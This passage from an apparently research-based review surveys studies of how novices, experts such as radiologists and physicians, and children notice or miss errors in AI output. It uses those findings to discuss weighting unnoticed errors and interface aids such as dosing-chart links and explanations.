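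Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people can learn where a translation system fails. Of the 45 people they recruited, 13 had basic French, 18 had intermediate French and 14 were fluent. Participants heard passages in French, read a machine translation of each sentence, and decided which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate program then tried to answer a question using the resulting text.

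The scoring rewarded people for finding the faulty sentence and leaving the rest alone. A right answer earned up to 12 points, less a deduction for each sentence sent back, and sending back the whole passage earned nothing. Participants lost 6 points if they left in an error that made the program answer wrongly. Of the 16 passages, 11 contained such an error.

The intermediate and fluent speakers improved over time, but the basic speakers didn't, even though the score after each passage depended on whether they had chosen well. The basic speakers tended to send back extra sentences to avoid the penalty. This helped somewhat, since the program answered correctly on 64% of their passages, compared with 70% of the fluent speakers'. But the extra sentences lost them points, and they finished with an average of 38.5, compared with 57.0 for the fluent speakers. The intermediate speakers averaged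 only 40.5, so knowing a little French did more to help people improve than to raise their total.

When people can't tell which outputs are wrong, they can protect themselves by distrusting many correct ones as well. Outside an experiment, that could mean paying for translations they don't need or giving up on a useful tool. The residual harm formula leaves out these losses because it counts only the harm from failures people don't catch.

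Whether people noticed an error depended on the kind of error as well as the reader. People quickly learned to spot translations that were incomplete or unnatural, and those where the system had misheard a word or handled noise badly. They found it hardest to use the topic as a clue, although the system made more mistakes about sport than about science. A single notice rate for "people with basic French" would not show these differences. As translation systems produce fewer clumsy sentences, readers will lose one of their best clues, and the remaining errors may be harder to notice.

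The experiment was small and used only one language pair. All participants could play the original audio, and even the basic group may have picked out some words. Someone with no knowledge of the language would probably do worse.

### Why the errors get past people

Some of Li's participants said they checked the chatbot only when it contradicted something they already believed, which explains part of the problem. This is a sensible rule for a pharmacist, who knows enough about doses to recognize a wrong one. It works badly for beginners, because a false statement about an unfamiliar subject doesn't contradict anything they believe. It is even worse for people with a mistaken belief, who will accept an error that matches it and may waste effort checking a correct answer. Shaw and Nave's puzzles posed the same problem, since the answer that felt right was wrong.

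Other participants thought that the chatbot knew better than they did. Li attributes this to how eloquent and confident chatbots sound. Among people, speaking clearly about a subject is some evidence of understanding it, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Long answers may add to the problem. In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that people caught more logical errors when the chatbot wrote less.

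People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often in Li's first experiment, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's study. But telling everyone to be suspicious could also make them less accurate when the chatbot is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to search for information, found that trust lowered their accuracy when the chatbot's first answer was wrong and raised it when that answer was right.

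People who are wrongly confident then see no reason to check. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident. In a later experiment, people were more often right on the puzzles they felt surer about. But their confidence was no higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, so it did little to help them decide when to doubt the chatbot.

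### Errors that models make by themselves

Researchers who plant errors know exactly what is wrong and can show it to every participant, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make by themselves. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined natural errors in feedback that a language model wrote on statistics exams. Some were wrong words and botched translations that students could easily spot. Others were convincing explanations that were wrong or incomplete. In six cases, for example, the feedback on two measures of correlation didn't mention that one of them, Spearman's, also works for ordinal data such as rankings. The paper assumes, without testing, that students would miss errors like these.

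*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) summarises an early test of natural errors with programmers. In that 2024 study, Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. More than half of the answers contained mistakes, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct ones written by people because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since current models write far better code and make different mistakes.

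Deutsch and Oca's own experiment had a much better result. They showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them correct and two with mistakes that the model had made unprompted. The students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions but also 21% of the correct ones, so some of the rejections came from general suspicion. Deutsch and Oca's conclusion that engineering students don't reliably detect such errors is pessimistic, given the 92% rate.

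This does not show that natural errors are easy to notice, because there were only two of them and the students had all studied mechanics or electromagnetism. More importantly, the survey had them judge whether each solution was correct, while Li's learners were trying to solve problems and had to think of doubting the chatbot themselves. Evaluators who ask people to mark answers as right or wrong will therefore probably overestimate what those people would notice in ordinary use.

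Natural errors can also be much rarer than planted ones. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors reviewed messages drafted by the tutoring model LearnLM. They flagged 5 of 3,617 drafts as factually wrong, or about 0.1%. One contained a stray Chinese word for "triangle", which most pupils would have noticed. If errors occurred at this rate and novices missed 85% of them, about 12 in every 10,000 messages would mislead them. Li's experiment shows how much an error can harm a beginner who encounters it, but not how much harm a typical tutoring chatbot does.

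Even this estimate may be too low. The tutors could flag only the errors they noticed, and pupils may relax when a tutor is nearly always right.

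## How far expertise protects

Experience helps people resist wrong AI advice, but even specialists often accept it. The clearest comparisons come from radiology, where researchers can show the same scan and mistaken suggestion to people at different career stages.

### The same mistake at different levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each scan. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

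Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested real software in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false alarm from the software. Each reader saw every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. The least experienced readers were residents in their first year of neuroradiology, the middle group were general radiologists, and the most experienced were neuroradiologists.

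| What the readers did | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the mammogram correctly when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Rated the mammogram correctly when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Rated the artery clear without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Rated the same artery clear despite a false alarm | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

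If each correct rating counts as a caught error, the most experienced mammogram readers missed 54.5% of the wrong suggestions and the least experienced missed 80.2%. A weight based on these figures would be only about 1.5 times as large for the least experienced readers as for the most experienced. The aneurysm figures give a ratio of about 2.1, compared with six in the invented example of the pharmacist and the parent.

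Kim's aneurysm study also shows why a baseline matters. The neuroradiologists called 63.3% of the arteries clear with or without the false alarm, so the software seems to have done them no harm overall. An evaluator who counted only the harm the AI added would give its false alarms almost no weight for neuroradiologists. Dratsch's radiologists always saw a suggestion, so they might have given some of their wrong ratings without one. Kim's study had only three readers in each group, so its results for the most experienced group could easily change with three different neuroradiologists.

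Rejecting AI advice more often doesn't necessarily mean noticing more of its errors. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* looked at cases where a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Professors of otology accepted the AI's diagnosis 65.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior ones. But when the professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, they ended up with the right one in only 11 of 26 cases. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an oesophageal disease, experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI's advice was correct. Testers should therefore count only rejections of wrong advice in a notice rate, and record rejections of good advice separately.

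### Physicians and language models

In a randomized trial, physicians with 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI still did worse when a language model's suggestions contained errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of both groups consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

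Physicians with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These scores measure accuracy, not how often physicians noticed the errors. They also cover all six cases, only three of which had flawed suggestions. If the errors did no damage to the other three, physicians lost about 28 points on the flawed cases. Some of that loss may come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice, because the comparison group had correct suggestions for the same cases.

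*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Those who also saw the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each suggestion scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the suggestions alone. Some physicians without the ratings probably accepted errors they knew enough to catch. However, the ratings came from three other language models, so they added information as well as a warning.

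Another experiment comes closer to measuring what doctors notice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors who treat skin conditions, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites passages from them. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. CORA's help raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

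In 48 decisions, the doctor's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The doctors kept their right answer in 31 of these, or 64.6%. When they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA, they kept it in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in 8 of 23. The citations may have persuaded doctors to switch, but doctors who were already sure of their answer may also have judged the citations more strictly. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations at random, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

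### Why knowledge is not enough

Automation bias can lead experts to accept something wrong or to overlook something missing. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, call these commission and omission errors. A pharmacist makes a commission error by approving the paracetamol overdose because the assistant recommended it, and an omission error by not thinking to look for a dangerous interaction that the assistant failed to mention.

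An AI's omissions can mislead even experts who are good at dismissing its false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten readers examined mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. For cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. For healthy scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the share that readers cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked around slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the 32-point drop in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

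Experts may not realise that they look less carefully after an AI finds nothing. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, none of 23 neuroradiologists and only 4 of 42 other radiologists said they did this. They were different people reading different scans, so they may have been right about themselves. But a tester can't measure how often experts notice AI failures by asking them how careful they are.

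Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate, with a time limit for half of the images. In about 7% of cases, a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct one. The time limit didn't make this more common, but it did push the experts' wrong estimates further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

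The 7% can't be compared directly with Chanda's results because they count different things. Chanda's doctors gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%), but they had only 48 opportunities to make that mistake and made it in 35% of them. An error rate for all cases can be low simply because the AI is usually right, so it is weak evidence of how well experts resist the AI when it is wrong.

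Even experts who see the right answer may not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists put breast scans into BI-RADS categories and recommended what to do next. When they had chosen the right category but the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they changed their recommendation to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. Two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Fear of a lawsuit would therefore lower their recovery rate, even though expertise had raised their notice rate.

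### When errors become rare

Experts may also pay less attention as a model improves, because they see errors less often. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% of answers to 1%, and the share of errors that experts notice falls from 80% to 30%. The improvement still helps, but missed errors fall by only about two-thirds, from 2% of answers to 0.7%, while total errors fall by 90%. Each remaining error is 3.5 times as likely to get past the experts, so its weight should rise by about the same factor.

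A large enough improvement in the model reduces missed errors even if experts stop checking, but a small one may leave more errors missed than before. Experts who notice 80% of errors miss a fifth of them, so the share they miss can grow at most fivefold. If the model's error rate falls by more than a factor of five, fewer errors will get through. Halving the error rate made no difference in the earlier example, but here, if the experts' notice rate also fell to 30%, missed errors would rise from 2% of answers to 3.5%.

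These notice rates are invented, and the experiments above can't supply real ones because AI errors were too common in them. Dratsch's radiologists got wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 scans, and the physicians given flawed advice in Qazi's trial got it for half of their cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice. Notice rates may be lower there. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag a scan when cancers become more or less common among the scans they read. If rare AI errors have a similar effect, experts in ordinary work will catch a smaller share of them than experts in experiments do.

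### What experts see and what they overlook

Scientists questioning a language model about their own papers are about as well informed as an audience can be. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) used such scientists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* to find out which errors experts recognise. First, two scientists and a model developer labelled the faults in 68 answers. Of their 49 labels, 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 from the scientists alone and 14 from the developer alone.

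One answer described how engineers had tested a microphone array before using it. Both the developer and the scientist noticed a problem, but only the scientist could have corrected it. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The scientist knew that it left out the main test, which had taught the team most of what it learned about improving the array, and that it misrepresented the order of events.

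The team grouped the labels into 20 kinds of error. Ten other scientists then examined answers about their own papers, first commenting freely and then using a checklist based on those errors. Before using the checklist, all ten noticed places where the model had misunderstood a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. One answer described a diffractive optic as working by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. This would sound plausible to most people because these are real optical processes, but the scientist saw at once that the answer had left out diffraction.

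However, only one of the ten scientists noticed the fabricated citations without the checklist, while eight found them with it. Anyone with a library catalogue can check whether a paper exists, so the scientists were weakest on an error that took little expertise to find. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know models often invent citations, and that checking them was too much work in a limited session.

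These figures show how many scientists spotted at least one error of a given kind, but not how many errors they missed, so they are not notice rates. The errors also came from Mixtral, a small and now old model, and current models probably make fewer and subtler mistakes. Testers can still learn from the pattern that an expert audience needs a separate weight for each kind of error, as the French speakers did in Han's translation experiment.

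Teachers have a similarly mixed record. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, showed 12 people with teaching experience an AI's scores for educational videos, including 26 scores that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The instructions warned the teachers that the AI could be wrong. The teachers rated how far they agreed with each score. If one planted error and one sound score were picked at random, the teachers would agree less with the planted error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

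### When expert and model are wrong together

An expert who would have made the same mistake as the model is unlikely to catch it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals test for this before adopting a model, by recording whether clinicians and the model fail on the same cases. In its example of a hypothetical hospital, clinicians get 9.5% of cases wrong and the model gets 7.5% wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases. The hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5%, about 2.1 times as many, so the clinicians are a weaker safeguard than their accuracy suggests.

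Chanda and colleagues' results make it possible to do the same calculation with real doctors:

| Doctor's answer before seeing CORA's | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 48 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. Before seeing its answer, the doctors were also wrong in 44 of these (48%), compared with 27% of the decisions where CORA was right. If their errors had been unrelated to CORA's, they would have been wrong in about 27 of the 92. After seeing CORA's answer, they corrected none of their 44 errors and kept their right answer in 31 of the other 48 decisions. They therefore ended up right in 34% of the decisions where CORA was wrong.

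This is much lower than the 64.6% Chanda and colleagues report, because their figure leaves out the questions the doctors had already got wrong. The lower figure is better for a weight, since harm can follow whether the model changes a doctor's mind or confirms a mistake. However, it understates how often the doctors noticed something wrong, because some may have rejected CORA's answer but stuck with a different wrong one. The public did somewhat worse in Shaw and Nave's experiments, rejecting and correcting about 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers, although the experiments used puzzles designed to mislead people.

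Shared errors are common partly because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that cancers radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI. They also mention a software engineering experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

Conversation can increase the overlap between an expert's errors and the model's. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial. The model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, but 3% of the time when it answered first. A doctor who mentions a mistaken hunch may therefore hear it back as what seems to be an independent opinion, so testers should measure notice rates in the order in which people will actually use the model.

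### What an expert's weight should depend on

Guessing a notice rate from a profession could make the weight badly wrong. The imaginary pharmacist in the earlier example left 14.5 of 100 points of harm. If the doctors in Chanda's experiment caught only 34% of errors, they would leave 66 points, more than four times as much. An evaluator who assumed that all medical professionals were as reliable as the pharmacist would heavily discount errors that these doctors often miss.

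People with the same job title also differ in how well they spot errors. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists checked reports for errors and found 67%, 53% and 45% of them. The reports were written by people, and the radiologists knew they were looking for mistakes, so the figures don't show how often they would catch an AI's errors in ordinary work. A rule that treats clinicians differently from patients, as US rules on medical software do, can't account for this variation among clinicians.

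Familiarity with AI may matter in addition to medical experience. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), inaccurate AI predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 9 points among those who had. The difference is small, and the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

Experts lose much of their advantage outside their own field. Kim's general radiologists were fully qualified but had only two to three years' experience in neuroradiology, and false alarms swayed them more than they did the neuroradiologists. People also tend to consult an assistant about things they don't yet know. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use language models for tasks they had already planned. At least eight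 had spent a year or less on the topic they were asking about.

Without a measured notice rate, an evaluator should treat professionals outside their field as novices. A pharmacist who asks about a tax return, for example, is in much the same position as the parent asking about paracetamol. This rule is probably too pessimistic for people in neighbouring fields, since Kim's general radiologists still resisted false alarms better than the residents did. A measurement could justify a lower weight for people in those fields.

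## What children notice

Teenagers in a French experiment accepted a chatbot's poor answers almost as often as its good ones. In *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 explored six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5. They rated each reply as giving no useful information, general or incomplete information, or the information they needed. The researchers separately judged replies good if they explained something and poor if they were vague, isolated or circular. Pupils gave one of the two higher ratings to 71.4% of the poor replies and 75.9% of the good ones.

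The 71.4% acceptance rate for poor replies probably overstates how often they misled pupils. A pupil who rated a vague reply as general or incomplete was right, but that rating counted as acceptance. Pupils may also have given the good replies more top ratings, which the combined figure would hide. The poor replies were shallow but not necessarily false. Still, pupils rejected poor replies outright only slightly more often than good ones (28.6% versus 24.1%).

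Pupils who recognised a poor reply asked a follow-up question in only 31.8% of cases, so they rejected and followed up only about 9% of all the poor replies. Some may have relied on what they already knew instead. On average, pupils explained about half of the six problems correctly.

Children may also get more failures. Each problem came with a suggested question, and the well-written suggestions produced good replies 84.4% of the time, compared with only 38.9% for questions that pupils wrote themselves. A tester who uses questions written by adults could therefore underestimate how often children get poor answers.

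Pupils who felt more confident about a subject beforehand were worse at telling good replies from poor ones. Adults who knew more mathematics did better in Steinbach's trial, but confidence isn't the same as knowledge, so testers shouldn't rely on children's own reports of what they know.

Children often missed false answers too. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed 26 middle-school girls screenshots of five ChatGPT answers. Three were wrong: a long multiplication, a list of scientific papers, and instructions for adding a line break to a comment. The girls marked each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure", and they called the wrong ones correct 59% of the time. They noticed a problem at most 41% of the time, even if "unsure" counts as noticing.

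Tidy presentation persuaded many of the children. They trusted the instructions because the steps were numbered, and the list of papers because it had dates and plausible titles. Seeing the steps of the multiplication reassured some girls but led others to redo the calculation. In one of the two groups, a few girls started checking it and others did the same. In that group, 36% accepted the answer, compared with 67% in the other.

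These are small studies of old chatbots, and in both the researchers asked children to judge the answers. Children may notice less in ordinary use, where even Li's adult learners reported only about 15% of errors.

### Whom children believe

Young children believe some people more than others, which psychologists call *selective trust*. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic experiment. A child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. Both then give information about something new, and the child chooses whom to believe. *Shall I Trust You?* cites research in which four-year-olds preferred the person who had been right and three-year-olds did not, although some studies find the preference in toddlers.

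Children also consider how old or familiar a person is, whether the person has seen the thing being discussed, and how sure the person seems. Even two-year-olds are more likely to copy someone whose body language is confident. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) tested what happens when confidence and accuracy conflict. They showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women talking about animals. Half of the children first heard one woman hesitantly say true things, such as that whales live in the water, while the other confidently said false things, such as that whales live in the ground. The women then made conflicting claims about unfamiliar animals, each in the same manner as before.

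Children who didn't know how accurate either woman had been sided with the confident one on 58.8% of the questions. Children who had heard her make mistakes sided with her on 40.5%. In that group, the younger half sided with her 49% of the time, and the older half, who were just over five or older, did so 32% of the time. So at around five, children begin to give more weight to a person's past accuracy than to how confident the person sounds.

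Children remain easy to mislead in subtler cases. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with two witnesses, each of whom was right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, while the other hesitated over the statement that turned out to be wrong. Adults later believed the witness who had hesitated, since she seemed to know when she was unsure. Five- and six-year-olds believed the confident witness, and so did adults whose attention the researchers had divided.

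A chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything resembles the first witness. It also usually gives the child one answer, with no second speaker to compare it with. Its record of accuracy can mislead children too, because they can check only the answers they already know. A six-year-old who gets true answers about whales and ducks is sensible to trust the chatbot, but has no way of knowing that it may be less reliable about medicine.

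Older children may also associate confidence with trustworthiness. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners in primary, middle and high school built chatbots and set how confident each one sounded, from 1 to 3. The averages were 2.68 for primary school, 2.62 for middle school and 2.29 for high school. The high-school students also made their chatbots more open about their limits. Each age group attended a different programme, so age may not explain the differences.

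Some learners chose high confidence even after lessons on how chatbots make things up. However, one middle-school pupil did so deliberately for a chatbot designed to give wrong answers, which suggests the pupil understood that a chatbot can sound sure and be wrong. Ozturk and colleagues also made the software produce plausible errors without telling the learners, but they don't report how often the learners noticed.

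### Aliens in sunglasses

Children who have seen obvious errors check new claims more carefully. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) first tested this with 60 children aged four to six. Each child heard 12 statements about animals from an electronic book and said whether each was true or false. Half of the children heard four plainly false statements, such as that zebras have red and green stripes, and a picture beside each false statement showed the truth. The other children heard only true statements. Even the children who heard false statements judged 84% of the scored statements correctly.

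The next chapter was about aliens called zorpies. It claimed that all zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses, and showed 20 of them in dark glasses. Children could tap a zorpie to remove its glasses, then accept the claim, reject it or check another zorpie.

Children who had heard false statements checked 6.63 zorpies on average, compared with 2.17 for the others. Several checked all 20 or nearly all, but the difference remained when the researchers capped each child's count at eight.

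In a second experiment, 62 children aged four to seven heard the animal statements as search results, each in a different voice so that they couldn't decide that one speaker was unreliable. The share of false statements ranged from none to 80%. Children who had heard more false statements checked more zorpies, though the trend was barely statistically significant. Older children, especially the seven-year-olds, adjusted their checking more. The first experiment had found no difference by age.

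Every zorpie had three eyes, so the extra checking found no exceptions. Orticio and colleagues used the number of zorpies each child had checked to simulate what would have happened if there had been some. The children who had heard errors would have found an exception more often. For example, if two of the 20 zorpies were exceptions, a child who checked two would have about a 20% chance of finding one, and a child who checked seven would have a 59% chance.

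### What an unnoticed error teaches

An error looks like one more true statement to a child who misses it. Orticio and colleagues expect missed errors to have no effect on later checking, but they could reduce it by making the source seem more reliable than it is. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 of a child's questions and get 20 wrong. The child spots 15 of the first assistant's errors and one of the second's. Both assistants are right 80% of the time, but to the child the first seems right 85% of the time and the second 99%. A child who behaves like those in the experiment will check the second assistant less, although its errors are harder to see.

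This is a reason to give unnoticed errors slightly more weight than the residual-harm formula does, because the formula treats each failure separately and leaves out how missing one error affects the child's chance of catching the next. It is unclear how large that effect is outside the laboratory. The children checked the aliens straight after hearing the animal statements, and Orticio and colleagues didn't register their plans in advance. They also mention a similar finding in adults, that blatant misinformation made people less susceptible to subtler kinds, but later studies failed to reproduce it.

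Some evidence suggests that seeing a real chatbot fail makes children more cautious. After Solyst and colleagues revealed which answers were wrong, one girl asked why anyone should trust ChatGPT with medical questions if it couldn't do a multiplication. But adults had pointed out the errors, and a child using a chatbot alone may have no one to do that.

Noticing an error may not help children if they blame themselves for it. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), Chinese middle-school pupils described chatbots that had invented references or distorted facts about literature and history. Many blamed their own phrasing for wrong answers and tried rewording the question. They were partly right, since better questions did get better replies in Abdelghani's experiment. But a pupil who blames the wording has little reason to doubt the next fluent answer.

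Checking is also much harder outside the experiment, where children could see the aliens' eyes with one tap and the pictures were always accurate. A ten-year-old who doubts a dose of paracetamol has to know to check the label or ask a pharmacist. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It*, nine- and ten-year-olds imagined using AI as an adviser when adults were unavailable, so no adult would be there to correct a mistake.

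Too many visible errors might make children dismiss things that are true. Most children in Orticio's experiments accepted the claim about the aliens once they had checked it, but in the second experiment, all four children who rejected it had heard mostly false statements about animals. So the findings aren't a reason for developers to leave mistakes in an assistant. A teacher can show children harmless mistakes without anyone relying on a wrong answer about medicine.

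### Puzzles that children can solve

Children can spot AI errors immediately when they have worked out the answer themselves. In *AI just keeps guessing*, Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a game called AI Puzzlers with 21 children aged 6 to 11. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after a change, and the player works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The children solved a puzzle and then asked the model GPT-4o to try it.

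Children expected the AI to succeed, particularly on puzzles they found easy, and some burst out laughing when it failed. Even children who couldn't yet read fluently quickly saw that its grids were wrong.

The model's written explanations were harder to judge. In one, GPT-4o wrote that it had turned the middle cells teal and kept the corners white, making a teal frame around a white centre. A ten-year-old thought the explanation was right and only the picture was wrong. An eleven-year-old in the same group pointed out that the frame's corners would have to be teal. The children were judging the same model's work on the same puzzle, so the explanations were harder to judge because of the form of the error, not the children's age. The University of Washington, where the researchers work, adds that children often lack the background knowledge to recognise false statements in text.

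Dangol and colleagues didn't count how many errors the children caught, and the setting made errors easier to catch. Adults sat with each group and asked questions, and the children had helped design technology before. Most importantly, they had usually solved the puzzle before seeing the model's answer, but children usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know.

Children's knowledge of the topic also matters. Dangol and colleagues cite research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily caught ChatGPT's mistakes on those subjects. A ten-year-old may know more about Pokémon than the paediatric pharmacist does. They also describe eighth graders, who are usually 13 or 14, copying down an AI-generated claim that Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts. A developer who could reliably estimate a user's age would therefore still know little about which errors that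 user will notice.

Dangol and colleagues didn't test whether the game made children warier of other chatbots. Newer models do better on these puzzles than GPT-4o did. A child who watches one of them solve every puzzle may trust it more afterward, including on medical questions.

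## Making errors easier to notice

The same person can miss an error in one form and catch it in another. Most scientists in Martin-Boyle's study spotted fabricated citations only with a checklist, and children who saw at once that GPT-4o's grids were wrong had more trouble with its explanations. The notice rate therefore depends on the output, the interface and the reader, and a developer can change the first two.

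An alternative to weighting is to help parents notice errors. If links to a dosing chart raised the parents' notice rate from 15% to 60%, and parents still corrected 90% of the errors they noticed, the residual harm would fall from 86.5 to 46. Weighting prevents harm only once the developer acts on it, and it covers only errors that testers have found, whereas a dosing chart could expose an error nobody anticipated. The developer also doesn't need to know who is asking, because everyone can have the same link. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly proposes that models should convey their uncertainty accurately so that people can judge how far to rely on them.

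### Catching errors or doubting everything

An aid can raise the notice rate by helping people tell wrong answers from right ones, which psychologists call *discrimination*. It can also raise the rate by making people distrust every answer. Suppose a parent reads 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. These counts are invented:

| Aid | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) |
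|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 |
| Link to a dosing chart | 12 | 8 |
| Warning on every answer | 12 | 40 |

Both aids raise the notice rate from 20% to 60%, so the residual-harm formula gives them the same result. But the warning also makes the parent reject 32 more right answers. It may still be worthwhile. If catching each extra wrong answer prevents 100 points of harm, the warning prevents 800, so it helps overall as long as rejecting a right answer does less than 25 points of harm. An unnecessary call to a pharmacist about a dangerous medicine probably does less than that. The warning makes less sense for homework, where a wrong answer does little harm and pupils lose something whenever they discard a good explanation.

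*Beyond Belief* (2026) tests ways to protect language models from misinformation, measuring how well the models tell true claims from false ones separately from how sceptical they are overall. Most of the methods changed the models' overall scepticism more than their ability to tell true from false.

### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a reply from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some replies gave only the answer, and others added an explanation, links to three web pages, or both.

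Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 adults to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from popular articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong, such as "Alberta" as the location of a study done in Scotland. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The rates for this experiment are estimates calculated from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance.

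| Experiment | What people saw | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer alone | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| | Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| | Answer and links | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| | Answer, explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | about 74% | about 9% |
| | Three paragraphs | about 81% | about 16% |
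| | AI explanation | about 41% | about 2% |

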